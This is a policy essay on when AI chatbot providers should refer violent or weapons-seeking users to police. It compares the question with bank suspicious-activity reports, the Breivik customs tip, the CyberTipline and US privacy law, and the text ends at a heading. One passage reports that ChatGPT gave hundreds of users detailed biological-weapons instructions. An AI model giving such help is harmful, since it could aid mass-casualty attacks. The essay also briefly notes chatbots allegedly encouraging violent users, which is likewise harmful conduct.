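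His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI handed over only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked replies that could show that he was writing a story, that he rejected a suggestion, or that the chatbot had encouraged him. A company should therefore send both sides of the exchange that worried its reviewers, and describe anything else in the account that weighs against their concern.

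OpenAI cites the Brazilian case as evidence that its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". It may be right, because a man who meant to kill his son would have been very dangerous. But an arrest shows only that the police took the report seriously, as they must when a child's life may be at stake. If the farmer is innocent, he lost almost eight weeks of his life and his contact with his son.

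### Users who asked about biological weapons

The Wall Street Journal reported on 25 July 2026 that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make and use biological weapons and poisons, and that it had given them detailed answers. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not tell the authorities, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). Experts who reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers accurate enough to help with a mass-casualty attack.

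OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* also records that OpenAI suspended the accounts and notified no one. The two summaries appear to describe the same investigation, so neither independently confirms the other. The claim that OpenAI notified no one does fit the rule it was using. The questions surged after an upgrade in the summer of 2025, around the time OpenAI decided not to report the future Tumbler Ridge attacker.

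Many of these people were probably curious, testing the model, or writing something. CybersecAsia notes that, in similar cases at other companies, nobody knows whether the users meant harm or wanted to see what the chatbot would do. Reporting them all to the police for asking one question would have been unfair to most.

But OpenAI had options between reporting everyone and reporting no one. A DNA supplier looks further into a worrying order before it calls the FBI. OpenAI could similarly have reviewed the banned accounts, a manageable few hundred, for users who had repeatedly returned to the subject, asked how to get materials, or said whom they wanted to hurt.

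Requiring that an attack be "imminent" before a user is reported works badly for weapons of mass destruction. Someone who means to shoot people may need only a gun and a few hours, but someone trying to make a biological weapon may spend months learning and failing. The attack is remote for most of that time, and by the time it is imminent the person may no longer need the chatbot. OpenAI's new rules from October, as Rijo describes them, limit how ChatGPT discusses past mass attacks, give teenagers less practical information about weapons, and let it end chats with users fixated on hurting someone. A separate reporting threshold for weapons of mass destruction, with no requirement that the attack be close, would do more to address this problem.

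### How low the threshold should be

A small calculation helps to show what people are disagreeing about. Suppose reviewers think there is a probability p that a user will attack someone. A referral does more good than harm if

p × s × H > (1 − p) × C

Here s is the chance that the police will prevent the attack once told, H is the harm the attack would do, and C is the harm a mistaken referral does to an innocent user.

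The following values are invented. Let C, the harm of a mistaken referral, be 1. Suppose that a killing is 1,000 times as bad, and that the police stop one attack in ten. The company should then report anyone who has more than about a 1% chance of killing someone. For an attack that would kill ten people, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. If a mistaken referral leads to weeks in jail instead of an awkward talk with an officer, C might be 20, and the threshold for a single killing rises to about 17%.

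The best argument for a low threshold is that when the possible harm is a massacre, even a small chance of it justifies calling the police. By this reasoning, the OpenAI staff who wanted to call the police could be right without believing that an attack was likely.

The main argument against reporting everyone who seems suspicious is that police time is limited. In the earlier example of a provider with a billion users, review left 720 planners among 10,720 suspicious people, about 7%. By the calculation above, the company should report all of them. But if the police can properly look into only 1,000 cases and pick them at random, they will reach about 67 of the planners. If the company instead sends only its 1,000 most worrying cases, and half of the planners are among them, the police will reach 360.

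Sorting cases well therefore matters more than the exact threshold. A company can't pick out the best 1,000 cases if it sends everything its software flags. But police forces can also sort cases, using criminal records and gun licences. This is a reason to send somewhat more cases than the company finds alarming, with a note on how strong each one is.

A low threshold may also make people hide what they are thinking. The closest evidence comes from psychotherapy. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California ruled in the Tarasoff case that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Many states then adopted their own rules. The economist Griffin Edwards compared states before and after these changes and estimated in 2014 that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because dangerous patients avoided treatment or therapists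 avoided dangerous patients.

That is one study of a rare crime, and states differ in many other ways. Talking to a chatbot also isn't therapy, and in some cases the chatbot allegedly made things worse. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that every extra report makes people safer, since a violent man who stops typing his plans into ChatGPT for fear of being reported is still violent and is harder to find.

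When a provider decides to ban a user for violence, it should also decide whether to refer them to the police. Companies often treat a ban as the cautious middle course between doing nothing and calling the police, but a ban tells the user that someone has noticed, and the company can no longer see what they write unless it catches them coming back. If the police do not know about the user either, nobody is watching a person who worried the company enough to lose their account.

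Disagreement between reviewers and their managers is also a useful signal. At OpenAI, several trained people apparently read the conversations and thought the police should know. A company could let a referral go ahead whenever two reviewers and one outside expert support it, and allow an executive to stop it only by giving written reasons that an auditor will read. This would lead to some mistaken referrals, but it would also make it much harder for an executive to quietly apply a higher threshold than the published one.

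### Should the law require a report?

In 2026 governments began to ask whether companies should keep making these decisions alone. Soon after the attack, Eby said he supported one national threshold for AI companies to report people who plot or threaten violence. A single rule would stop careless companies from opting out and take the decision away from people who worry about headlines.

Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, thinks a law requiring AI companies to report online threats is possible but difficult. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), she said that requiring companies to report every suspicion was "just not workable", because the police couldn't handle the reports, which would include a lot of harmless behaviour. Canada considered a reporting requirement in 2021 and dropped it after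 strong objections. Laidlaw expected a legal minimum would probably be close to the policy OpenAI said it already had.

The one change Laidlaw wanted was for the police to investigate when a company has real concerns that someone threatens other people's safety, even if the threat is not imminent. She finds it hard to see how to write that into law without opening "the floodgates". The pressure on banks to report defensively shows why she worries.

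The federal government responded by introducing Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. According to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary, companies with large AI chatbots would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot encourages serious violence or suicide, take emergency measures in a crisis, and publish a digital safety plan. A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce these duties with fines of up to 5% of global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater.

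Canada's online safety bill does not require companies to report violent users to the police. Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, welcomed the bill but said the province had asked for that requirement. Marc Miller, the federal minister in charge of the bill, told her the government wanted guidelines on when platforms should report, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

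Sharma asked in September for changes to the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, thinks this is unnecessary because existing offences, together with the duties in C-34, would give police and prosecutors what they need, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026). But his argument is mostly about chatbots that encourage violence. If a company's chatbot refuses every request and the company then tells nobody, it may have done everything C-34 requires, depending on what "emergency measures" turns out to mean.

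MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that the bill was still before the House of Commons heritage committee on 5 December, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year. The governing Liberals have a majority, so the minister will decide which amendments survive. Most of the debate has been about a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and about the definition of hate speech.

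The United States has no general federal duty of this kind. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would make developers of the most advanced models report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days, and tell congressional leaders about the worst within 48 hours. It would probably have helped by forcing OpenAI to disclose that ChatGPT was answering questions about biological weapons. But as CybersecAsia describes it, the bill covers what models do, so the reports might not have identified the users to the FBI. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

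Courts may create a duty before any legislature does. OpenAI argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn". It has a point, since a therapist knows the patient, has professional training and treats perhaps a few dozen people at a time. The families can reply that trained reviewers at OpenAI had read this user's conversations and urged the company to act. A ruling limited to cases that people have reviewed would be much narrower than a duty to find every dangerous user. But it could also tempt companies to review fewer cases, because the duty would not cover the cases they hadn't reviewed.

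A law could avoid both problems by requiring companies to publish a reporting threshold, have trained people review serious flags, record why they did or did not report, and let a regulator inspect a sample. The regulator could punish a company that ignored its own procedure, as the DEA punished Masters, and spare one that made an honest mistake. C-34's safety plans could include such a rule with little redrafting. Safety advocates have said that the bill's value depends on details still to come (The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026).

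### Five invented users

The table applies three thresholds to five hypothetical people. Under the "specific plan" threshold, the company reports only a user who seems to have chosen a target, a means and a time. Under "credible risk", it reports a user when trained reviewers who have read the whole account think there is a real chance that the user will seriously hurt someone, even if not soon. This threshold is closer to Laidlaw's suggestion than to OpenAI's rule, which still requires the danger to be imminent. Under "any serious flag", it reports every account that the software flags for violence or weapons.

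| User | Specific plan | Credible risk | Any serious flag | A better first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist who has shared eleven chapters of a thriller asks how the villain might poison guests at a wedding | No | No | Yes | Help with the scene but leave out working details |
| An employee writes "I could kill my manager" after a bad review, then asks for help with a CV | No | No | Yes | Respond to the anger and look again if it returns |
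| A virologist at a known university asks how changes to a virus affect its spread | No | No | Yes | Offer trusted access and check the university post |
| A teenager has spent weeks admiring past school attackers and says their classmates deserve the same, but mentions no date or weapon | No | Probably | Yes | Get a specialist to read the whole account the same day |
| A person with no stated job or laboratory asks how to obtain a dangerous pathogen and wants to avoid a supplier's questions | No | Yes, unless a good explanation checks out | Yes | Refuse, save the record and ask a biosecurity expert |

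The strictest threshold leads to no reports, and the loosest leads to a report on every user. The middle one flags two users whom most readers would want investigated. This is easier with invented users, because the table includes facts about them that a reviewer would have to work out.

The novelist's villain has a target, a means and a time because the plot needs them. A tired reviewer working through a checklist could therefore report the novelist and dismiss the teenager, who has none of the three. The eleven chapters are the best evidence that the wedding is fictional, so the reviewer has to see them along with the flagged message.

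If the employee writes a week later that he has bought a gun and knows when his manager locks up, he has moved from talk to preparation, and the company should report him under any of the three thresholds. His earlier remark then becomes important evidence, and the company's case is weaker if it deleted the remark when it dismissed the flag. But a company that kept every angry remark forever would hold an enormous file on people who did nothing.

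The loosest rule would harm the virologist most. She may ask questions like this every working day, so the software would report her repeatedly, and her name would accumulate in police records because she was doing her job. Checking her university post takes a few minutes and settles most of the doubt, but not all of it, as the scientists in Anthropic's report showed.

The teenager's case is the closest to Tumbler Ridge and the hardest to judge. Many teenagers are morbid, and a police visit could humiliate a lonely boy who needed help. Telling a parent may be better if the company knows how to reach one. In rare cases of acute distress, OpenAI already notifies parents who have linked their account to their child's, without showing them the conversations. Telling a parent fails if the parents are in danger themselves, as the attacker's mother was in Tumbler Ridge. When a specialist thinks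 an attack is a real possibility, the company should call the police and mention the teenager's age and state of mind, so that officers can bring someone who knows how to talk to him.

The person looking for a pathogen has threatened no one and may never do so. The request is alarming because the person wants to avoid questions that an honest scientist would expect to answer. In the United States, a provider could ask one of the FBI's weapons-of-mass-destruction coordinators to assess the request before disclosing the user's name.

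## Making sure someone acts on the reports

A company can report the right person and still prevent nothing if the police don't read the report and act on it. Norway's security service, PST, had Anders Breivik's name for more than seven months before 22 July 2011, when he killed 77 people by bombing the government quarter in Oslo and then shooting people at a youth camp on the island of Utøya.

### The tip about Breivik

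The name came from an adviser at the Norwegian customs directorate, which had joined Global Shield, an international project to monitor trade in chemicals that can be used in bombs. 22. juli-kommisjonen (2012), the official commission on the attacks, traced the tip. The adviser noticed that a Norwegian had imported one of the chemicals from a small Polish seller. The seller had a website in Norwegian, and fireworks hobbyists discussed it online. He looked up payments to the seller in Norway's currency register and found 63, from 41 people. On 3 December 2010 he sent PST the importer's details and the 41 names. Breivik's payment of 121.22 kroner (about $20) was the smallest on the list.

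Around the same time, the postal service told the adviser that it was seeing more cheap parcels of chemicals from Poland and feared that some could go into explosives. He asked the civil protection agency, which confirmed that all the chemicals in the shipment he had found could be used in explosives. Private citizens could lawfully own them, but the agency recommended telling the police. He forwarded its answer to PST on 6 December. He seems to have done everything that someone reporting a concern could do.

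PST had given customs a contact but had not decided who would work on what customs sent. The contact thanked the adviser and searched PST's register for the importer, but not for the other 41 people. He took the emails to the section that deals with weapons of mass destruction, which turned them down because it handled exports and the emails concerned imports. Managers spent months discussing whether to spend any time on lawful chemicals and who should handle them. One counterterrorism officer who specialised in weapons had wanted the case since February, but he needed approval from his manager, who was waiting for a more senior manager. PST gave him the case on 28 April 2011. He replied that he was about to be away for ten weeks and would get to work on it over the summer.

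According to the commission, the documents were still waiting for him on 22 July. The archive log in PST's *Evalueringsrapport* (2012), the service's own review, shows that staff closed the December email on 5 May with a code meaning that no action would follow. The two accounts may describe different copies, but in either case nobody investigated.

PST's first public account was wrong on the details. Three days after the attacks, its head, Janne Kristiansen, said the service had received a list of 50 to 60 names in March, according to Naharnet's *Police*. She may have said March because the email reached PST's archive on 10 March.

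### Would acting on it have stopped him?

PST thinks an officer who checked the 41 people in December 2010 would have found nothing that made Breivik stand out. Its reviewers reconstructed the searches that the officer could have made and found 20 of the 41 in police registers. Thirteen owned guns legally and two had some link to explosives. Breivik had a fine for graffiti and a conviction for riding a moped while drunk, both from the 1990s, and two registered guns.

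22. juli-kommisjonen replied that PST had imagined only its usual way of working. Global Shield came with a list of risk indicators, and Breivik matched several. He had recently set up a company, and goods for what was supposedly a farming business went to a flat in Oslo. Customs and postal records could have shown that he had also imported a bulletproof vest, a helmet with a visor and a gun part. The commission's conclusion, in the 22 July Commission's *22 July Gjorv Commission Report Summary in English*, was that PST "could have become aware of the perpetrator", but that there were no grounds for saying it could and should have prevented the attacks.

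That seems fair, but the argument about Breivik distracts from the other 40 people on the customs list. After the attacks, PST decided to contact 139 people, most of whom it found through firms that Breivik had dealt with. It was concerned about 12 of them and paid special attention to two, whom it suspected of buying chemicals for explosives. Both had been on the customs list, and one was arrested. So, including Breivik, at least three of the 41 people on the list (about 7%) were people a security service would want to know about. The precision is about the same as in the earlier example of an AI provider with a billion users, but here an officer had 41 people to check instead of 10,720.

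PST's staff also had a reason to hesitate before registering a name. The service may keep an unverified tip for four months while it looks for more information, and must then delete it if it finds none. The commission had little doubt that this rule allowed PST to register all 41 names. But the reviewers' survey of PST's staff found that some thought the rule was stricter than it was, and many worried about being criticized for registering someone wrongly. The bodies that oversaw PST looked for names it should not have kept, but nobody checked whether it had ignored a warning.

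### What happens to bank reports

American banks have the opposite problem. Banks and similar institutions filed about 163,000 suspicious activity reports in 2000 and 732,000 in 2008, according to *Bank Secrecy Act*, the GAO's 2010 testimony to Congress. Financial firms of all kinds filed about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year.

Investigators do use the reports they get from banks. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) describes a survey of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, in which more than 72% said they had used these reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. They most often found the reports useful for identifying new suspects or expanding existing cases. Agencies with direct access to FinCEN's database searched it for about 133,000 cases in 2018, 31% more than in 2014.

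The banks' own figures look much worse. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade body for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them about 2017, when they reviewed some 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 SARs. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of SARs led to any follow-up from law enforcement. If that rate held for all 640,000, law enforcement followed up on about one alert in every 600.

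Both surveys could be accurate, because they measure different things. The institute's members pay for all this work and would like to do less of it, so they have an interest in a low number. Their figure also leaves out every case in which an investigator read a report in the database and never contacted the bank. GAO's figure can make the reports look more useful than they are, because it counts investigators, not reports. A detective who found one useful SAR in four years is part of the 72%.

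Nobody can settle how useful bank reports are, because the police mostly don't record when one helped them. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that FinCEN therefore cannot give banks comprehensive feedback on which of their reports were useful. After more than two decades of reporting, banks that want to write better reports still have to guess what makes one useful.

Some of the people who could use the reports can't easily see them. More than 85% of federal law enforcement offices could search the database directly, compared with 54% of state agencies and 1% of local ones, according to American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*. Local police can ask for a search, but few did, although many investigate fraud.

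The burden is also uneven. At the 11 banks and credit unions that GAO studied, complying with these rules in 2018 cost between about $14,000 and $21 million. This was about 2% of running costs at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. If lawmakers copied the system for AI, it would probably be hardest on small companies, while the largest providers could absorb the cost.

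In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators eased some of the paperwork. They told banks that they don't have to record why they decided not to file a SAR, or run a separate review of each customer they have already reported to see whether the activity has continued. Dropping the separate reviews is sensible. The other change saves time, but it does away with the kind of note whose absence helped the DEA catch Masters.

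Banks also want to raise the dollar amounts that trigger a report. GAO found that doubling them would have cut SARs by 21% in 2018, but police agencies feared losing useful information. A higher threshold removes reports of small transactions, however strong the suspicion. Breivik's $20 payment, for example, was the smallest on his list.

### Why banks report when in doubt

The people GAO interviewed for its 2010 testimony said the number of SARs had grown mainly because software had begun to flag far more activity and because regulators had publicly punished a few banks, which made the others nervous. The punishments have since become much larger. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to failures in its controls against money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Between 2015 and 2018, examiners cited about 23% of banks each year for breaking some part of the rules, but a bank faces no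 penalty for filing a useless report in good faith.

A short calculation, with invented numbers, shows where this leads. Suppose that writing a SAR costs a bank $200. If the bank stays silent about a transaction that turns out to be criminal, there is a 5% chance that a regulator will find out, and the average fine is $1 million. Silence then has an expected cost of $50,000 multiplied by the probability p that the transaction is criminal. The bank saves money by filing whenever

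p × 50,000 > 200

which means whenever p is above 0.4%. At that point 249 out of every 250 reports concern an innocent customer. Doubling the fine lowers the threshold to 0.2% and makes it 499 out of 500. The bank is behaving quite reasonably, because neither the officer's time nor the customer's privacy appears anywhere in its sum.

Fining companies for useless reports would be a poor remedy, because they would keep quiet about doubtful cases, some of which are real, and because a reasonable report can still turn out to be wrong. It would be better to inspect samples of both the cases a company reported and those it dismissed, and to judge whether each decision made sense at the time. Norway's overseers looked only for people registered wrongly, so PST's staff became timid. American examiners mostly punish banks for what they failed to report, so banks file too much. If a regulator checks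 AI providers only for unnecessary reports, they will miss more real cases, and if it checks only for missed cases, they will send more unnecessary reports.

Software may make defensive reporting worse. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil, 2026) argues that banks' AI systems increasingly determine what counts as suspicious, by matching patterns that nobody defined in advance. People still review the alerts, but there are so many, and the models are so hard to interpret, that the software's output can settle the decision before a person makes it. The customer can't offer an innocent explanation, because the bank isn't allowed to mention the report. The paper doesn't measure these effects, but its argument applies with some force to an AI provider whose software flags a conversation, summarises it for the reviewer and drafts the referral.

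### The CyberTipline

The CyberTipline, which NCMEC runs for reports of child sexual exploitation, is the closest thing to a national reporting system for what people do online. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*, it received 21.3 million reports in 2025, or about 58,000 a day, and they contained more than 61.8 million images, videos and other files.

In 2024 Shelby Grossman and colleagues at Stanford published a study of why the police struggle with these reports. They interviewed 66 people at platforms, police forces and child-safety groups, and spent three days at NCMEC. Officers were overwhelmed by the volume, but their main problem was deciding which reports to investigate first, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*.

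An officer may receive two reports, each about a person who uploaded one illegal image. One leads nowhere and the other leads to someone who is abusing a child, but nothing in the reports shows which is which. According to researchers writing in Lawfare, officers said they spent time on cases they later wished they had put aside, and feared they were passing over children in danger.

Stanford Law School's *Stanford Internet Observatory’s CyberTipline Report* identifies three problems: platforms send incomplete reports, NCMEC's technology could do more to help officers sort them, and the law limits what NCMEC and the police can do with what they receive. The first is the most relevant to an AI provider because the sender can fix it with little effort. A platform usually knows more than it sends, such as whether the user has uploaded similar files before or has been messaging children.

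Few interviewees wanted to scrap the CyberTipline, and many called it enormously valuable. The researchers agreed that the duty to report is a strength, and police rescue children because of these reports. The problem is that the law requires companies to report what they find but largely leaves the quality of the reports up to them.

The number of AI-related reports can be a misleading measure of how widely criminals use AI image generators. NCMEC recorded 4,700 such reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But according to NCMEC, 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's AI services and contained nothing the police could act on.

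Amazon had been using hash-matching to find known abuse images in the data it collected to train its models. The company says none of its reports to NCMEC concerned AI-generated material. Bloomberg reported that all 380,000 reports Amazon sent in the first half of 2025 flagged known images of real victims, according to a researcher's post at Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law. Amazon said it had told NCMEC in 2024, when it set up the reporting channel, that it would not have enough information to make these reports actionable, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Amazon has not said where the images came from.

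Amazon was right to look for the images, remove them and warn NCMEC. But the police gained no suspects from a million reports, and the public got a false picture of what AI was being used for. The more worrying reports were a small part of the total. They included more than 7,000 about users who had made or possessed AI-generated abuse images and more than 30,000 about users who had tried to make them.

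Reports from chatbot companies are also growing quickly. OpenAI made about 80 times as many in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Finds Child Sex Abuse Material*. The rise may come from more users, better detection or more abuse, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which.

### What to agree with the police beforehand

An AI provider sends the police hundreds of referrals a quarter, not millions, so it can avoid most of these problems by making a few arrangements in advance.

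An AI company needs a police contact who can assign a case the same day, and a deputy who can do so when that person is on leave. The Norwegian customs adviser had learned that writing to PST's general mailbox was fairly pointless, so he first approached an officer whose name he had got from a colleague. The official contact he was given later could pass a message on but could not make anyone deal with it. OpenAI has promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, and their usefulness will depend largely on whether they can assign cases.

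AI companies and the police should also agree on a standard form for reports. Drug distributors each used their own definition of a suspicious order, so the DEA could not compare their reports. A form makes it harder to leave out inconvenient details, such as reasons to think the user is harmless, and lets an officer find the threat without reading pages of conversation. It should require enough context to judge the threat, but not everything in the user's account. If a user has threatened his manager, the police need to find out whether he has a gun, and what he may have said about his health, marriage or politics won't help them do that.

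Urgent cases should go by telephone to someone on duty, with the form to follow. Programme designers are more likely to neglect ordinary referrals. PST had a round-the-clock centre for urgent messages, but everything else went to a duty manager, who sorted it on top of a full-time job. One senior manager told 22. juli-kommisjonen that one to four documents a day had no natural owner. PST also set few deadlines and had no clear plan for cases whose officer fell ill or went away. Ordinary referrals therefore need a deadline too. If nobody has taken a case within, say, five working days, the company should be able to call someone more senior.

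Many users will be in another country. The Brazilian referral passed through the FBI and a ministry before it reached the police, and each step can add a delay or a misunderstanding. Big providers should have direct contacts in the countries where they have the most users and send a copy of each report to the FBI, which can step in if a message gets lost. They can keep the longer route for countries whose police they have reason to distrust. Ten days after his first email, following a terrorist attack in Stockholm, the customs adviser sent what he knew about the Polish seller to Interpol and directly to the project's contacts in Poland and Sweden.

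Banks have asked for feedback on their reports and mostly not received it. At OpenAI's scale, giving it would take little police time. If an officer needs ten minutes to record how each case ended, 200 referrals take about 33 hours a quarter. Doing the same for 4.6 million SARs would occupy nearly 400 people all year, which partly explains why nobody does it, although a random sample would be manageable. The police can't always share details, but they can nearly always choose between a few plain answers: a real danger, a reasonable concern that proved harmless, a report not worth sending, or too early to tell. A company told thirty times that reports about the same kind of conversation weren't worth sending can change its software.

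If a report leads nowhere, both sides should delete it on an agreed date. Otherwise a person who once wrote something stupid to a chatbot may find it in a police file ten years later. Norway's four-month limit is a useful starting point, but deletion can also erase the record of someone who turns out to be dangerous. PST pointed out that if it had registered Breivik in December 2010, it would have had to delete his record in early April, shortly before he moved to the farm where he built the bomb. The commission answered that an officer who had used the four months to investigate might have learned that Breivik was buying a pistol, which could have justified keeping his name for longer.

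No single retention period will suit every case. A threat against a manager usually fades or escalates within weeks, so four months is long enough. Someone trying to obtain a pathogen may need years, so a provider and the police could reasonably keep that report longer if a named person has to renew it and give a reason each time.

### A model report

The table shows what a good referral might contain, using an invented case. A man in Portugal has been using a chatbot made by an American company.

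| Field | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Channel | Urgent. Telephoned at 14:10 Lisbon time on Tuesday; this form sent at 14:40 |
| Sent to | The company's named contact at Portugal's criminal police, with a copy to the FBI |
| Sent by | The senior reviewer on duty, with a direct telephone number that someone answers at night |
| The concern in one sentence | The user says he will take a gun to his former workplace on Friday night and make the shift manager "pay" |
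| Who the user seems to be | Name and email address from the account; location estimated from the internet connection. Identity not checked, and someone else may use the account |
| What he wrote | Eleven messages from the past nine days, in full and in Portuguese, with dates. He names the warehouse and the manager, asks when the night shift starts, and says his uncle keeps a hunting gun |
| What the chatbot replied | All eleven replies, in full. It refused to help and gave him a crisis line. In one early reply it agreed that the manager had treated him badly |
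| Reasons for concern | He has chosen a person, a place and a day. His anger has narrowed from the company to one man |
| Reasons for doubt | He wrote two crime stories on the same account last year. On Sunday he said he was "only letting off steam" |
| What the company does not know | Whether the uncle or the gun exists, whether he was really dismissed, and whether he has told anyone else |
| Who decided | Two reviewers and an outside psychologist, who all supported the referral |
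| State of the account | Open. The user has not been told. The company will decide on a ban after speaking to the officer |
| What was left out | Conversations about other subjects. The police can ask for them by making a data request |
| Reply wanted | Confirmation today that an officer has the case; one of the four agreed answers about the outcome within 30 days |
| Deletion | Both sides delete the report after four months unless the police have opened a case or record a reason to keep it |

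An officer can read this in about three minutes and will know to check next whether the uncle has a gun licence. The check takes one search, which the company could not run.

The field for reasons for doubt would be the first to disappear if nobody insisted on it, because a reviewer who has decided to call the police wants them to take the call seriously, and the crime stories weaken the case. But the officer who visits the man needs to know about the stories. If the man says he was writing another one, the officer can ask to see the first two. The field also protects the company, since a report that mentioned the stories is much easier to defend if he turns out to be harmless.

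The chatbot's replies will sometimes embarrass the company that sends the report. In the invented case, the chatbot sided with the user against his manager, and a company lawyer might prefer to leave that out. An agreed form that always requires both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies takes that choice away from the company.

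## What the law lets a company tell the police

The fictional referral about the man in Portugal contains eleven private messages, so sending it means giving a customer's words to the state. US federal law prohibits such disclosures, with exceptions. Canadian law allows them in some circumstances, and European law may require them.

### The American emergency exception

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what companies that carry or store people's messages may reveal. The U.S. Code section *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* bars them from knowingly revealing the contents of a communication to anyone unless an exception applies.

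A referral about violence usually depends on the exception for emergencies. A company may give the contents of a user's communications to a government body if it believes in good faith that someone's life or physical safety is in serious danger and that the disclosure can't wait. Van Dort, in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, an article for a University of Minnesota law journal, notes that companies may report under this exception but never have to. The exception covers only communications that relate to the emergency, so a company that sends a user's entire history along with one threat may be breaking the law.

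Congress made the exception easier to use soon after creating it. The 2001 version required a reasonable belief in "immediate" danger. In 2002 Congress dropped that word and required only a good-faith belief. OpenAI's requirement that a risk be "imminent" is therefore partly its own choice, although the Act still requires an emergency that can't wait. The teenager who has admired school attackers for weeks is a borderline case. The person looking for a pathogen is harder to fit under the exception, because few reviewers could honestly say that telling the police next week would be too late.

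Anthropic's privacy policy lets it share data to prevent serious harm to property, but the emergency exception covers only danger to people. If the Act applies to Claude, Anthropic would need another exception to report a user who planned to burn down an empty warehouse. The most likely one is consent, but lawyers could dispute whether accepting a privacy policy counts as consent.

The Act also defines a government body as an agency of the United States or of one of its states. Read literally, the exception lets an American company give a conversation to the FBI but not to the police in Vancouver or Brasília. That may be one reason the Brazilian referral went through the FBI. A provider that wants direct contacts with foreign police should settle the question with its lawyers before an urgent case arrives.

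### Does the Act cover chatbots?

Congress wrote the Act for email and rented computer time. Someone typing into a chatbot is writing to a machine, so a company or prosecutor might argue that no communication takes place.

Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the Act does apply. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the exchange between a browser and a website as a communication, even though a computer is on the other end, and have treated search queries and web form entries as contents. Prompts look much the same, and she thinks the chatbot's replies count as contents too. The government seems to agree, since a Homeland Security agent cited the Act when seeking a warrant for ChatGPT data, though Pfefferkorn admits the agent may have copied the wording from an old template.

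Speakers on a panel that the law firm Perkins Coie summarised also thought that many chatbots probably fall under the Act. But part of the ban protects only data that a company holds solely to store or process for the customer and may not read for any other purpose. Many AI companies train their models on conversations unless the user objects, so this part may not protect those conversations. In 2024 a California appeals court used similar reasoning to put Snap and Meta outside the Act, and the state's supreme court agreed to review the decision.

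An AI company could also try to avoid the ban by claiming to be the recipient of whatever its users type, since the Act lets the recipient of a message consent to its disclosure. If courts accepted either argument, users would have to rely mostly on state privacy law and the company's own promises.

### When the police ask first

When police request data, the Act requires them to obtain anything from a subpoena to a warrant, depending on the data. Company policies add to this. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Anthropic releases data to governments only in response to valid legal process, or in an emergency that may lead to "imminent physical harm or death". That is stricter than the privacy policy that governs Anthropic's own referrals. OpenAI requires a warrant for conversations. Pfefferkorn finds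 the policy of xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, more ambiguous because it lists a subpoena, a court order or a warrant without saying which applies to conversations. Even so, the FBI got a warrant when it wanted a suspect's Grok prompts.

The police can also ask a company to keep data while they seek a warrant. OpenAI will preserve a user's data for 90 days and extend this once by another 90. This makes it safer for a company to send only the messages about the threat, because the police can still get the rest later if a judge agrees. OpenAI's Irish company serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and requires a court-authorised order under Irish law before releasing their data, except in emergencies. Police from other countries usually have to go through their governments.

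The Fourth Amendment may also protect Americans. It bans unreasonable searches and usually requires the police to get a warrant. But in 1976 the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in records the bank kept. Under this "third-party doctrine", people lose protection for much of what they hand to a company. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) found that, as of May, federal courts did not appear to have decided whether the doctrine covers chatbot histories.

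The Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine the following month in Chatrie v. United States, holding 6–3 that the police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location data from a company (WilmerHale, *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, 2026). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The ruling concerns location data, but a year of conversations with a chatbot can reveal far more than a few hours of someone's movements, so it would be odd if the police needed a warrant only for the location data.

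Police can also use a warrant to identify a user from a prompt. In September 2025, federal investigators knew a suspect in a child exploitation case only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover agent about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek, and had shared the reply. The investigators obtained a warrant for the identity of whoever had typed that question. Few people will have asked it, so the warrant was narrow. A warrant for everyone who asked about a common poison would also identify novelists, worried parents and chemistry students. OpenAI's policy requires a request to identify the account "unambiguously", which gives the company grounds to refuse a warrant that broad.

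None of this protects a user from a referral. Chatrie limits what the police may take from a company, but in a referral the company offers the data before the police ask for it.

### Canada and the European Union

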